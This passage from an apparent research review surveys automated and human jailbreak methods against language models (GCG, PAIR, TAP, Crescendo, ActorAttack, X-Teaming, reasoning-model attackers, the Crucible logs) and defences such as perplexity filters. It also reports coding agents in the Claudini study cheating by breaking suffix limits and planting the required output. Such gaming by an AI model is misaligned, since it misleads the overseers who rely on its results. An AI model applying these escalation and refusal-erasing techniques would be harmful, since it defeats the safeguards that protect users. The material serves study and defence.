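The difference in time is much smaller, because GCG can evaluate candidates in large batches. Chao and colleagues measured 1.8 hours for GCG on a powerful GPU and 34 seconds for PAIR, a ratio of about 190. PAIR cost less than three cents per jailbreak and needed no special hardware.

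The figure of twenty queries also excludes requests where PAIR failed. PAIR's successes against GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average, but it failed on 52 of 100 requests and used the full ninety queries on each. That makes about 5,800 queries for 48 successes, or roughly 120 per success. For Vicuna, where PAIR rarely failed, the same calculation gives about 22.

Where the queries go also affects how easily a company can spot an attack. GCG makes its 256,000 evaluations on the attacker's own copy of an open model, where the company behind the final target cannot see them. When Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on GPT-4, they needed at most four queries per request. PAIR's search is far shorter, but all of its queries appear in the company's logs. TAP is somewhere in between, since it discards some prompts before sending them, which requires extra work by the evaluator.

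The two approaches also depend on different feedback. GCG needs exact probabilities and gradients, but doesn't need the target's answers until the end of the search. PAIR and TAP need informative replies, so stock refusals would hamper them, though they could still keep starting over.

### Perplexity filters and the first round of adaptation

Nothing in GCG's loss rewards readable text, so its suffixes usually look like gibberish. This gave defenders an easy way to detect them. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

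perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here n is the number of tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 29,885 for GCG suffixes, about what you would get by drawing each token at random from a list of 30,000. The median was 23 for suffixes from a method designed to keep them fluent.

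Within two months of GCG's release, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two such filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). One measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other measured it in short segments to catch nonsense inside a long readable request. Both blocked all or nearly all of the GCG prompts on five open models. The first also flagged about 6% of ordinary prompts, and the second about 9%. Jain and colleagues thought these rates were too high to reject flagged prompts outright and suggested passing them to another defence instead.

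Jain and colleagues then attacked their own filters by adding fluency to GCG's objective, but both aims were hard to satisfy at once. When they put as much weight on fluency as they could without making the attack useless, most suffixes passed the first filter but only a fifth passed the second. With a shorter suffix, about a third passed the second. Attacks on image classifiers had usually beaten this kind of detector, so they wondered whether text might be easier to defend.

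By March 2024, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) had found that a perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary GCG suffixes from natural prompts. It also found that an adapted attack could produce inputs with lower perplexity than the natural prompts. The difficulty Jain and colleagues had run into therefore came from the limits of their search method.

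PAIR and TAP largely avoid the problem because language models write their prompts. In tests by Chao and colleagues, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. PAIR's rate fell from 48% to 40% on GPT-4 and from 51% to 17% on GPT-3.5, so fluent prompts did not reliably evade the filter. But the test was static, because the researchers found the prompts on undefended models and then sent them to defended ones. PAIR therefore could not adapt its prompts to the filter.

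Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern for instructions hidden in emails. A perplexity filter was extremely good at catching unreadable instructions and poor at catching readable ones.

Fluent wording is less effective against a filter that checks the model's answer. *Logit-Gap Steering* describes a test on thirteen models in which a newer version of Llama Guard checked the replies. GCG's success rate fell from 65% to 9%, and that of the paper's best fluent suffixes fell from 77% to 18%. TAP did much better against an earlier Llama Guard, falling only from 90% to 84% on GPT-4, while PAIR fell from 60% to 39%. The comparison is loose because the filters and targets were different. Mehrotra and colleagues also ran their searches with the filter in place, so a blocked answer counted as a failed attempt and the program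 kept searching.

### Searching for strategies

PAIR and TAP start each new request without any record of which strategies, such as role-play, worked on earlier requests, though several later programs do keep one.

In *ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a judge scores each attempt from 1 to 10, and another model then writes up what can be learned from it. These notes go into three lists, all empty at the start: reusable strategies from full successes, partial successes with suggestions for improvement, and advice from failures on what to avoid. When a new request arrives, the program looks up the notes from similar requests and gives them to the attacker.

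With a limit of ten queries per request, ASTRA succeeded on an average of 81% of 400 requests across eight models from 2024 and 2025, compared with 31% for PAIR and 35% for TAP. The limit puts both at a disadvantage, since PAIR normally has ninety queries and TAP often uses more than ten. Two other methods, based on fixed templates, reached 60%. The notes still clearly helped ASTRA. In tests on five of the models, its average fell from 72% to 49% when Liu and colleagues stopped the program from looking anything up. It fell to 62% when they replaced the ten-point score with pass or fail, presumably because the program could no longer distinguish a near miss from a flat refusal.

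ASTRA's successes took 2.4 queries on average, but this average excludes failures, and later requests benefited from the queries made for earlier ones. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant of the eight models, ASTRA succeeded on 36% of requests. If each failure counts as ten queries, it needed about 22 queries per success on that model.

Another approach recombines ideas that people have already come up with. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, used about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics, all written by people and gathered from the internet. Combining one request with two tactics gives more than eight trillion possible instructions for the attacker. An earlier system picked combinations at random. Zymet and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to predict which ones would work, updating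 it after every attempt. Over 10,000 attempts on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, this raised the success rate per attempt from 9% with random choice to 45%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, likewise merge features from published attacks into a single prompt.

### Agents that write the attack program

In all these systems, researchers wrote the search program, and it stayed the same throughout. In 2026, two groups had coding agents do the programming too. Both used "autoresearch", a loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had published in March, in which an agent edits a program, runs it, checks the score and tries again.

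In *AUTORISE*, a Microsoft paper, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave Claude Code a Python program that generated jailbreaks using nine known techniques. The agent could change anything in the program except the code that ran the tests and scored the results. If an edit raised the score, the system kept it. Otherwise, it restored the previous version. The score rewarded variety as well as success, to discourage the agent from repeatedly rewording one good prompt.

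To test whether this freedom helped, Gautam and colleagues ran three versions against GPT-4.1 for thirty rounds each. In the first, the agent could only adjust numbers, such as how often to use each technique. In the second, it could also add new techniques written as plain-language templates. In the third, it could rewrite the whole program. Average success per attempt in the later rounds was 46%, 64% and 79%, respectively. These gaps are large, but their exact sizes are uncertain because each version ran only once, on one target.

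They then collected 200 successful prompts from a separate run and tested this fixed set on five models that the agent had not attacked. The average success rate was 40%, compared with 23% for the best of eight existing prompt collections. The rate was 88% on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of a model used in the search, but 23% on Kimi-K2.5 and 3% on GPT-5.2. A second run, aimed at two harder models, produced prompts that worked 12% of the time on GPT-5.4, where none of the older collections exceeded 1.4%. A prompt that had worked on GPT-5.4 worked again only about 29% of the time.

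The two runs took about fifteen hours and cost $116 in total, or roughly seven cents per jailbreak for the easier models and 29 cents for the harder ones.

How much the agent invented is debatable. The nine starting techniques came from people, and the agent's instructions included further techniques and hints for attacking advanced models. In the harder run, 97% of the successes came from two techniques that Gautam and colleagues describe as the agent's inventions, but both closely resemble methods that human researchers had already published. The agent may have worked out for itself which target each technique suited, which is useful but different from inventing the techniques.

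### Claudini and the human library

*Claudini* (2026) applies the same loop to gradient-based methods like GCG. Its agents write algorithms that use a model's gradients to find suffixes, rather than writing prompts themselves, and the researchers then run those algorithms under a fixed computing budget. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, which started with the code and results of 33 existing methods, including GCG and many of its successors.

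In one experiment, the agent's best algorithm got 32 of 40 harmful requests past an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI, compared with 19 for the best existing method. But the existing methods ran with their standard settings, and the paper warns that comparisons with untuned methods can exaggerate an improvement.

In a second, more demanding experiment, the agent developed its algorithms on three small models by trying to make them output a random string of tokens. Random strings have no meaning to exploit, so only a better search could help. The researchers then tested the algorithms on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, although the agent had never worked on that model or on prompt injection. The best existing method succeeded on 82%, and this time the researchers had first tuned the existing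 methods with a standard automatic tool.

The agents made most of these gains by combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few newer ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again, such as changing some tokens at random. Two agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other on Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same basic combination.

The agents also cheated. Once one run had no legitimate improvements left, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the permitted limit and start each search from the previous best answer. This lowered the score it was minimising but did not help on new requests. An agent running on GPT-5.5 put the required output directly into the starting input. The researchers left that version out of the main comparison, and it later did worse than the tuned existing methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B.

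To measure how much the agents relied on the human-made library, the researchers repeated the random-string task with GCG as the only starting method. The score was again a loss, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 when it started with all 33 methods and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03, respectively.

The strongest existing method scored 3.78 with its standard settings and 1.70 after automatic tuning. So Claude, starting from GCG, beat the best untuned human method but not the best tuned one. The agents had internet access, so this did not test whether they could invent an attack from scratch. Claude found another published attack online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress.

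The library therefore accounts for much of the improvement, at least with these agents and this set-up. The paper presents its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, because its agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher could have tried out part of one. It also argues that anyone proposing a new defence should have to show that it withstands this kind of attack. For now, the resulting algorithms need gradients, so an attacker can run them on open-weight models but not directly on closed ones.

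## Conversations over many turns: human red-teamers, then machines

GCG, PAIR and TAP each produce a single message, and by mid-2024 several research groups had published defences that stopped nearly all such attacks. But someone using a chatbot can reply to a refusal, change the subject, or ask for a little more each time. Scale AI, a commercial red-teaming company, had its own testers attack four of these defences over whole conversations. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that the testers got harmful answers to most of the requests, including many on which every automated attack had failed.

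### Four defences and a professional red team

All four defences were modified versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with no filter or other safeguard outside the model. RR, better known as Circuit Breakers, disrupts the model's internal states when it starts a harmful answer, so that it produces gibberish instead. CYGNET, a closed model from the company Gray Swan AI, uses a similar mechanism. LAT trains the model to stay safe even while something disturbs its internal states, and DeRTA trains it to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start.

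At least six red-teamers attacked each defence. Most had tested three or more leading language models before those models were released. They used an ordinary chat window, saw only the model's replies, and could choose between three levels of randomness.

The requests were 240 items from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. One red-teamer had up to thirty minutes for each. If the attempt produced only a partial answer, a second person started again without seeing it. A reviewer checked every apparent success, and if the reviewer rejected it, another red-teamer tried and another reviewer checked the result. Finally, GPT-4o screened the approved conversations and removed 6% to 12% of them, depending on the defence. These checks make the human success rates more likely to be too low than too high.

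Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-message attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on the three open defences. For CYGNET they took the automated results from its developers' own paper. The table gives the share of the 240 requests on which each kind of attack worked:

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5% | 8% | 52% |
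| LAT | 6% | 10% | 75% |
| DeRTA | 35% | 68% | 88% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The paper's main finding is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates. In these tests, that applies to LAT and CYGNET. People succeeded about half the time against RR, and DeRTA was already vulnerable to automated attacks. CYGNET had looked stronger than RR against automated attacks, but people broke it more often, so a low automated success rate was a poor guide to how well a defence would resist a person.

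Successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average. Although the defences didn't keep the red-teamers out, they made the models worse for ordinary users. In a survey afterwards, red-teamers complained that RR produced gibberish in response to certain words, even in an innocent question about what doctors do, and that one such reply ruined the rest of the conversation. One wrote that all the models were too safe to be useful and that they would look for something else to use.

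Li and colleagues also tested unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. They asked an unlearned model 43 questions about biology that could help with both medicine and weapons. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and found the thirty-minute limit too short, so the team lifted it and stopped the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The red-teamers recovered some of the answers, so at least some of the knowledge was evidently still in the model. Their success rate was about 26 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined, but lower than against any of the HarmBench defences.

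Scale published the successful conversations as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, with 2,912 prompts in 537 jailbreaks, an average of about 5.4 each. It includes the red-teamers' notes on their tactics but leaves out the models' replies and many conversations on sensitive subjects.

### People or turns?

The study compares people who had many turns with programs that had one, so the results can't show whether the attacker or the format made the difference. Resources also differed, since up to three people could work on a request with no limit on queries, while the programs ran at their default settings. Li and colleagues explicitly warn against reading the figures as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red-teaming is superior.

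Whatever the reason the attacks worked, the defences were not robust, because a realistic attacker with a chat window could get past them in a quarter of an hour. But this doesn't show that the attacks worked because they took many turns. Skilled people limited to one message might have done nearly as well, and so might a program that could hold a conversation. About 92% of the successes on HarmBench took more than one turn, but this is weak evidence that the extra turns mattered, since someone who rewords a failed first request has also used two turns.

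Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, kept the human-written content fixed and changed only the format. They merged the user's messages in each of the 537 conversations into a single message, using three different layouts, and sent both the original and merged versions to four models. Across the twelve combinations of model and layout, the single message did better in six and worse in six, with an average gain of less than two percentage points. The paper's headline gain of up to 17.5 points uses the best of the three layouts for each conversation, which gives the single-message version three tries and the original only one.

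These comparisons counted a reply as a success if it scored at least 0.25 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. If only a perfect score counts, the single message did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons. So merging the messages usually still got something harmful out of the model, but it got a complete answer less often.

The experiment was also somewhat unfair to the long format. Red-teamers had written these conversations in response to Llama-based defences, but Ha and colleagues replayed them to other models, so the later messages could not take those models' replies into account. The experiment also does not show that anyone could have written the merged messages without first having the conversation. It measured how finished attacks perform, but the many turns may have been most useful while the red-teamers were still looking for an attack that worked.

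### Why a model's own replies can move it

One of the red-teamers' tactics was to ask a series of questions that seem harmless separately but add up to a harmful request. Li and colleagues compare it to Crescendo, a Microsoft attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. In Crescendo, each new message refers to something in the model's last reply and asks for slightly more. Russinovich and colleagues liken this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

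Suppose a visitor asks the theatre's bot what makes a good backstage password. The bot recommends something short and easy to remember, such as a flower. The visitor asks for a few examples, and then asks which of them would suit this theatre. The last message doesn't mention a secret, and "them" refers to words the bot supplied. A filter that checks only the visitor's messages, one at a time, would find little to flag.

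This works on a language model without anything like a human sense of commitment, because the model's own replies are part of the text it continues. After a helpful discussion of a subject, it is more likely to keep helping than to suddenly refuse. The bot that had to begin with "With pleasure!" was in a similar position, except that the user dictated its opening, while in Crescendo the model writes the lead-in itself.

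Russinovich and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 70B with a mild task, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. They asked it for a short history of swearing, then a history of that word, and then a paragraph using "it". They estimated the chance of compliance from how likely the reply was to begin with "Sure" instead of "I", as in "I cannot". The chance was 99.9% after both histories and 17.3% without the first. If the last message named the word instead of saying "it", the chance fell below 1%, even with both histories still in the conversation.

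They also fed the model its last reply one sentence at a time before making the final request. The chance of compliance rose as the text accumulated, and it still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence. Sentences in which the model noted that the word was controversial interrupted the rise. The test covered one harmless task on one model that is now old, and the first word of a reply is only a proxy for the rest. But the final request was the same with and without the earlier history, so the difference in compliance must come from the context.

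The same mechanism may explain why Ha and colleagues' merged messages worked so well. They asked the model to answer a series of questions in order, so it had already written its answers to the others by the time it reached the most harmful one. Much of the build-up could therefore take place inside a single reply.

### Machines take over the planning

Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand on seven chat models, with ten tasks and at most four attempts at each. They succeeded in all but one of the seventy combinations of model and task, although in two cases a filter on the service then blocked the output. Several tasks were fairly mild, such as a rant full of swearing.

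They then automated the attack with GPT-4 as the attacker. The program gives GPT-4 a description of the technique, some examples, a summary of the conversation so far and a judge's score for the target's latest reply, and GPT-4 writes the next message. If the target refuses, the program deletes the question from the target's conversation and tries a different wording, up to ten times. Only the attacker keeps a record of the refusal, so a finished attack can look like a conversation in which the target never objected.

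Each of the fifty harmful requests got ten independent runs of up to ten rounds. On average, 56% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 83% against Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten runs succeeded for 98% of requests against GPT-4 and 100% against Gemini Pro. PAIR, also with ten runs, averaged 40% against GPT-4 and 33% against Gemini Pro, and succeeded at least once for 76% and 80% of requests, respectively.

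ActorAttack, later renamed ActorBreaker, plans the conversation beforehand, whereas Crescendo's attacker improvises each message. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) borrowed the idea of an actor network from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who counted books and institutions as actors alongside people. Given a forbidden request, the attacking model lists people and things connected with the subject, such as someone who became known for it or a book about it. It picks one, works out a chain of topics from it to the request, and writes a question for each step.

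The attacking model drafts these questions one at a time. After each question, it generates the answer the target would probably give and uses that answer to write the next question. Ren and colleagues reasoned that models trained on similar data would reply in similar ways, so questions drafted using one model's answers should work on another. An optional last stage rewords questions that the real target refuses. Without that stage, ActorAttack is a static attack written anew for each request, although the result looks like a responsive conversation.

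ActorAttack used GPT-4o as the attacker, with three conversations of up to five queries for each HarmBench request. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-4o, 79% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 60% to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. No other attack in the comparison exceeded 14% on o1-preview.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several models. A planner writes a set of plans, each with a character for the attacker to play, a setting, and a route from neutral topics to the forbidden one. An attacker writes the messages, and a verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score drops, an optimiser rewords the message. If a plan ends before the attack succeeds, the planner extends it based on the conversation so far.

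The usual budget was ten plans of up to seven turns, with up to four rewordings per turn. With it, the success rate was 94% on GPT-4o, 87% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 98% on DeepSeek-V3. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the paper reports 96%, but with fifty plans of up to ten turns, so a single request could take five hundred messages before any rewording. Successful conversations lasted only around four turns, so their length doesn't show the size of the search.

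With the same large budget, X-Teaming jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 68% of requests. Rahman and colleagues report a slightly lower rate for ActorAttack on that model, 67%, but Ren and colleagues, who developed ActorAttack, report a rate clearly higher than X-Teaming's.

ActorAttack's success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 79% to 21% after the model was given extra safety training on ActorAttack's conversations. X-Teaming, however, succeeded on 92% of requests to the retrained model. The retrained model had apparently learned to resist one planner's style of conversation, much as earlier models had learned to recognise DAN prompts.

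*SEMA*, from 2026, also removes the human-made strategies. It trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, starting from conversations the model generated itself. The reward accounts for "intent drift", the tendency of a long automated conversation to move away from the original request, which can mean that the target cooperates but gives the attacker a useless answer.

### Reasoning models as attackers

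Crescendo's automated version and X-Teaming both needed a purpose-built program to keep the attack on course. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can do much of this planning themselves. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four of them written instructions and a forbidden goal and left them to talk to nine target models. Each conversation began with "Hi!" and lasted ten turns. They tested 70 requests and counted an attack as a success only if the target gave detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

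The paper's headline success rate of 97% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the four attackers got a full answer from at least one of the nine targets. Each request had 36 attacker-target pairs in which to succeed. The rates for individual targets varied widely. With all four attackers pooled, DeepSeek-V3 complied with 90% of the requests, GPT-4o with 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet with 3%, or two requests.

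The attackers differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a full answer from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 tended to reveal its tactics to the target before using them, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped once it had succeeded, in some cases because it identified the content as harmful and refused to continue, while Grok 3 Mini kept prompting for more detail.

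Two control experiments help to explain the results. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, the targets almost never gave a full answer; the highest rate was 4%, for DeepSeek-V3. They then used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker and gave it the same instructions. On a random subset of the requests, only four of 900 replies received the top score, so ten turns alone were clearly not enough. The attackers' reasoning is the most likely explanation, although the researchers tested only one non-reasoning attacker and Qwen3 did badly despite its reasoning.

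The attacking models weren't especially inventive, since most of their techniques were already in the researchers' instructions. They flattered the target or tried to build rapport in 85% of cases, and often claimed an educational purpose. Automating the attacks did save labour. Li and colleagues needed trained people for up to half an hour per attempt, whereas here people wrote one set of instructions and the models held all the conversations.

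### More turns or more tries?

*Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) objects that many turns may help mainly by giving the attacker more tries. Repeated tries raise the success rate whether the attacker sends them in one conversation or in ten. A fair test would compare a ten-turn conversation with ten separate messages, and let the attacker learn from each refusal in both cases. Hagendorff and colleagues used a single message in their direct-request control, which doesn't address the objection.

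The size of the budget certainly affects the published success rates. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 requests. They first gave each attack roughly its original settings, with up to fifty queries, and then cut all of them to ten queries with no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The results for the three attacks described above were:

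| Attack and target | Original settings | Ten queries | Ten queries, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo on GPT-4o | 74% | 79% | 67% |
| X-Teaming on GPT-4o | 88% | 72% | 60% |
| ActorAttack on GPT-4o | 65% | 31% | 20% |
| Crescendo on GPT-5 | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| X-Teaming on GPT-5 | 57% | 32% | 25% |
| ActorAttack on GPT-5 | 35% | 15% | 11% |

ActorAttack and X-Teaming succeeded much less often when they could no longer restart with a new plan, so part of their success did come from extra tries. Crescendo, the oldest and simplest of the three, did almost as well without restarts. When Zhang and colleagues compared ways of writing the messages, the two that adapted each message to the conversation so far worked best. They also found that running Crescendo's single strategy repeatedly, with some randomness, eventually worked about as well as X-Teaming's collection of different plans.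 These results don't settle the dispute, because every attack in the study used many turns.

X-Teaming's own tests allow a rough check. Against the retrained Llama model, with ten plans and no rewording, its success rate rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight. Eight turns allow four times as many queries. If those queries were simply independent tries, the rate should have risen to at most

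1 − (1 − 0.195)⁴ ≈ 58%

The actual rise was much larger, which suggests that later turns benefited from earlier ones. But X-Teaming's plans deliberately start with neutral topics, so a two-turn version barely reaches the harmful request, and a program designed for single messages would have made better use of two queries. The test set was also small. The percentages are consistent with 41 requests, each worth 2.4 points.

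Other studies also find that the build-up matters. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, tested the components of ActorAttack and found that adding more starting points helped less and less, while removing the chain of topics made the attack substantially less successful on every target. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt in each format and found that conversations exposed more weaknesses than single messages aimed at the same goals. However, each conversation contained several messages, and the single messages were generated by a different method.

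Escalation therefore seems to have a real effect. The swear-word experiment is the clearest evidence for it, because the same final request succeeded in one context and mostly failed in another, which repeated tries cannot explain. It is much less certain how much escalation contributes to the large gaps between multi-turn and single-turn attacks, because in most of the comparisons the multi-turn attacker also had more queries, a better attacking model or a more lenient judge.

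The answer affects which defences a developer should use. Limits on queries and bans on suspicious accounts hinder repeated attempts, but do little against an attacker who needs only one well-planned conversation. Stopping gradual escalation requires a safeguard that checks the whole conversation. Training a model to resist single-message attacks may not protect it against multi-turn ones, or vice versa. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that prompts with identical content could succeed in one message but fail when spread over several, or the reverse. In its tests, a language model acting as a judge was a promising guard against multi-turn attacks, provided it was capable enough to follow them.

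Hagendorff and colleagues tested a simpler defence. They attached a fixed reminder to every incoming message, instructing the target to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for something harmful or escalated towards it. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages produced a full jailbreak. The test covered ten requests and one attacker, and the researchers did not measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt.

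## 1,674 people attacking thirty practice targets: the Crucible logs

Scale AI's professional red-teamers did far better than the programs in the same study, but the researchers had decided which method each attacker would use. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) examines attackers who chose their own methods on Crucible, a free website where anyone can attack practice AI systems. Its logs cover 400 days from February 2024 to March 2025, during which 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts on thirty targets. Those who used programs solved targets more often than those who typed every prompt, which the paper presents as an advantage of automation.

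The researchers all worked for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells automated security testing. CrowdStrike (2026), a larger security company, has since announced an agreement to buy Dreadnode for its automated testing. Dreadnode gains from the conclusion, but that is no reason to distrust the logs.

Many of the targets resembled the theatre's bot. In these, the model's instructions contained a "flag", a long secret string, and the user had to extract it. In other challenges, users had to steer the model into writing a particular phrase, get a protected table out of a database, or make an agent run forbidden commands. Most targets ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, neither a leading model by then. Users saw the model's replies, which gave them plenty of feedback. They could type into a chat page or connect a program, and Crucible supplied sample code.

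A user succeeds by submitting the right string, or flag. This is a clear strength of the logs because the results don't depend on a judge's opinion of what counts as harmful.

### Telling people from programs

Users did not say whether they were using a program, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They first grouped the queries into sessions, each a run of queries from one person to one target with gaps of no more than five minutes.

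The researchers used simple rules to label the obvious cases. A session with more than 1,000 queries, or more than forty within a minute, counted as automated, and a session with ten or fewer queries counted as manual. These rules covered 7,603 sessions, and the researchers labelled another 159 by hand. They then trained a classifier to recognise automation from signs such as the number of queries, the regularity of their timing and the variety of internet addresses. Finally, they used Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o to read the sessions the classifier had marked as suspicious.

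The researchers labelled 868 of the 19,823 sessions as automated. A vote from either model was supposed to be enough for that label, but GPT-4o alone flagged 881 sessions, so the published numbers don't quite fit the rule. The researchers think they probably mislabelled some methodical people as programs.

The rules are also likely to mislabel some automated attacks as manual. A program that found the flag within ten queries would initially get the same manual label as a person who typed three prompts and left. Because the initial labels depend partly on the number of queries, the rules also guarantee some of the difference in volume that the paper later reports as a finding.

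### The results, and what they count

The paper measures success rates with a different unit, the user-challenge pair, which covers everything one person did on one target. A pair counts as automated if any of its sessions was automated, even if the person typed the winning prompt by hand.

| Approach | User-challenge pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
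| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both (hybrid) | 187 | 63.1% |

The paper gives the rate of automation inconsistently, as 5.2% of users, 5.2% of attacks and "3-5% of users". The 5.2% is the share of pairs that used automation, 347 out of 6,627. These totals don't show how many different people those 347 pairs involved.

A similar slip affects the number of attempts. The paper gives an average of 472.5 per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. But 868 sessions of 472.5 attempts would make about 410,000, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the averages refer to pairs instead, they give almost exactly the right total:

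347 × 472.5 + 6,280 × 8.0 ≈ 214,200

The automated pairs made up only 5% of the total but produced about 77% of the queries. Dividing the queries by the solved pairs gives roughly 680 queries per solve with automation and 17 by hand. An operator watching for unusual volume would have a good chance of noticing the programs, but most people who succeeded by hand would look like ordinary users.

The reported solve times are also inconsistent. Successful manual attackers took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated ones 11.6 minutes, which makes manual attackers 7.7 times as fast, but the paper says they were 5.2 times as fast "in median cases". The larger figure may come from pooling all targets and the smaller from comparing times on each target separately, but this is a guess.

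The recorded solve times also included hours when people were asleep. On one target, whatistheflag4, the median solve took 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with automation. The average, however, was much longer by hand, at 321 hours compared with about 36 minutes with automation, presumably because a few people came back weeks later and solved it. Averages are therefore a poor measure of how long people worked.

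*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the lack of a standard definition of success in red-teaming. The definition matters in the Crucible paper, where the same logs give a success rate of 1.97% per query and 48.8% per pair.

### Why 472 tries did not guarantee success

The 1.97% makes a useful test of the formula for repeated tries. If every query had that chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be

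8 queries: 1 − (1 − 0.0197)⁸ ≈ 15%

472 queries: 1 − (1 − 0.0197)⁴⁷² ≈ 99.99%

People working by hand actually solved 48% of their targets, and people using programs solved 69.5%. The formula makes the manual attackers look much less successful than they were and the automated ones much more successful.

The main reason is that the targets varied widely in difficulty. On pieceofcake, the easiest, 28% of queries succeeded, so eight independent tries would have a 93% chance of at least one success. People working by hand solved it 95% of the time. Only 0.03% of queries succeeded on brig1, the hardest, so even 472 independent tries would have about a 13% chance.

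People also tend to stop once they have the flag, so hard targets receive far more queries than easy ones. 311 people sent Brig1 alone 55,201 queries, about a quarter of the dataset. Pooling all the queries therefore gives hard targets far too much weight, and the resulting 1.97% underestimates how well a typical person's first few prompts did.

The average of 472.5 queries per automated pair is also misleading, because most automated efforts were probably much shorter. The busiest user sent 37,698 queries, about as many as eighty average automated pairs combined, while the median user sent 18 across all targets.

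Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that when targets differ in difficulty, the average failure rate over repeated tries falls much more slowly than the rate for any single target, because the hardest targets make up more and more of the remaining failures.

Imagine a set of targets whose success rates per try are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After *k* tries at each, the expected share still unsolved is

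∫₀¹ (1−p)^k dp = 1/(k+1)

After nine tries, 10% remain. If every target had a success rate of one half, which is the same average, only 0.2% would remain.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues show that if the number of targets with a success rate near *p* is proportional to p^(b−1) as *p* approaches zero, the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). When many targets are nearly impossible, *b* is small and the unsolved share shrinks slowly. They found this pattern in jailbreaking data on 159 harmful requests, except on Llama 3 8B. Every request eventually worked on that model, so there were no nearly impossible ones to slow the average. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) accepts that averaging unequal rates shapes the curve but disputes that it is a clean power law.

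Real attempts also aren't independent of each other. People learn from the target's replies, and many of the programs that Mulla and colleagues saw adapted to them too. But if a program keeps trying variations of a hopeless idea, another hundred queries will help very little.

Persistence sometimes works. In one automated session against popcorn, a chatbot guarding a database table, the first 613 queries failed. The 614th produced a refusal followed by the table's contents, including the flag. Mulla and colleagues argue that a person would have abandoned this approach after a few dozen failures. The manual attack they contrast with it took twelve queries and succeeded by presenting the secret as the answer to a guessing game.

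### Did automation cause the difference?

People decided for themselves whether to use programs, so the gap of 22 percentage points could come from the programs, the people who used them or the targets they chose.

Someone who can find a flag in two minutes has no reason to write a program, so people would tend to automate their attacks on harder targets. Mulla and colleagues think this may exaggerate the benefit of automation on the hardest targets. It could equally hide a benefit in the overall figures, because a disproportionate share of automated attacks would be on hard targets.

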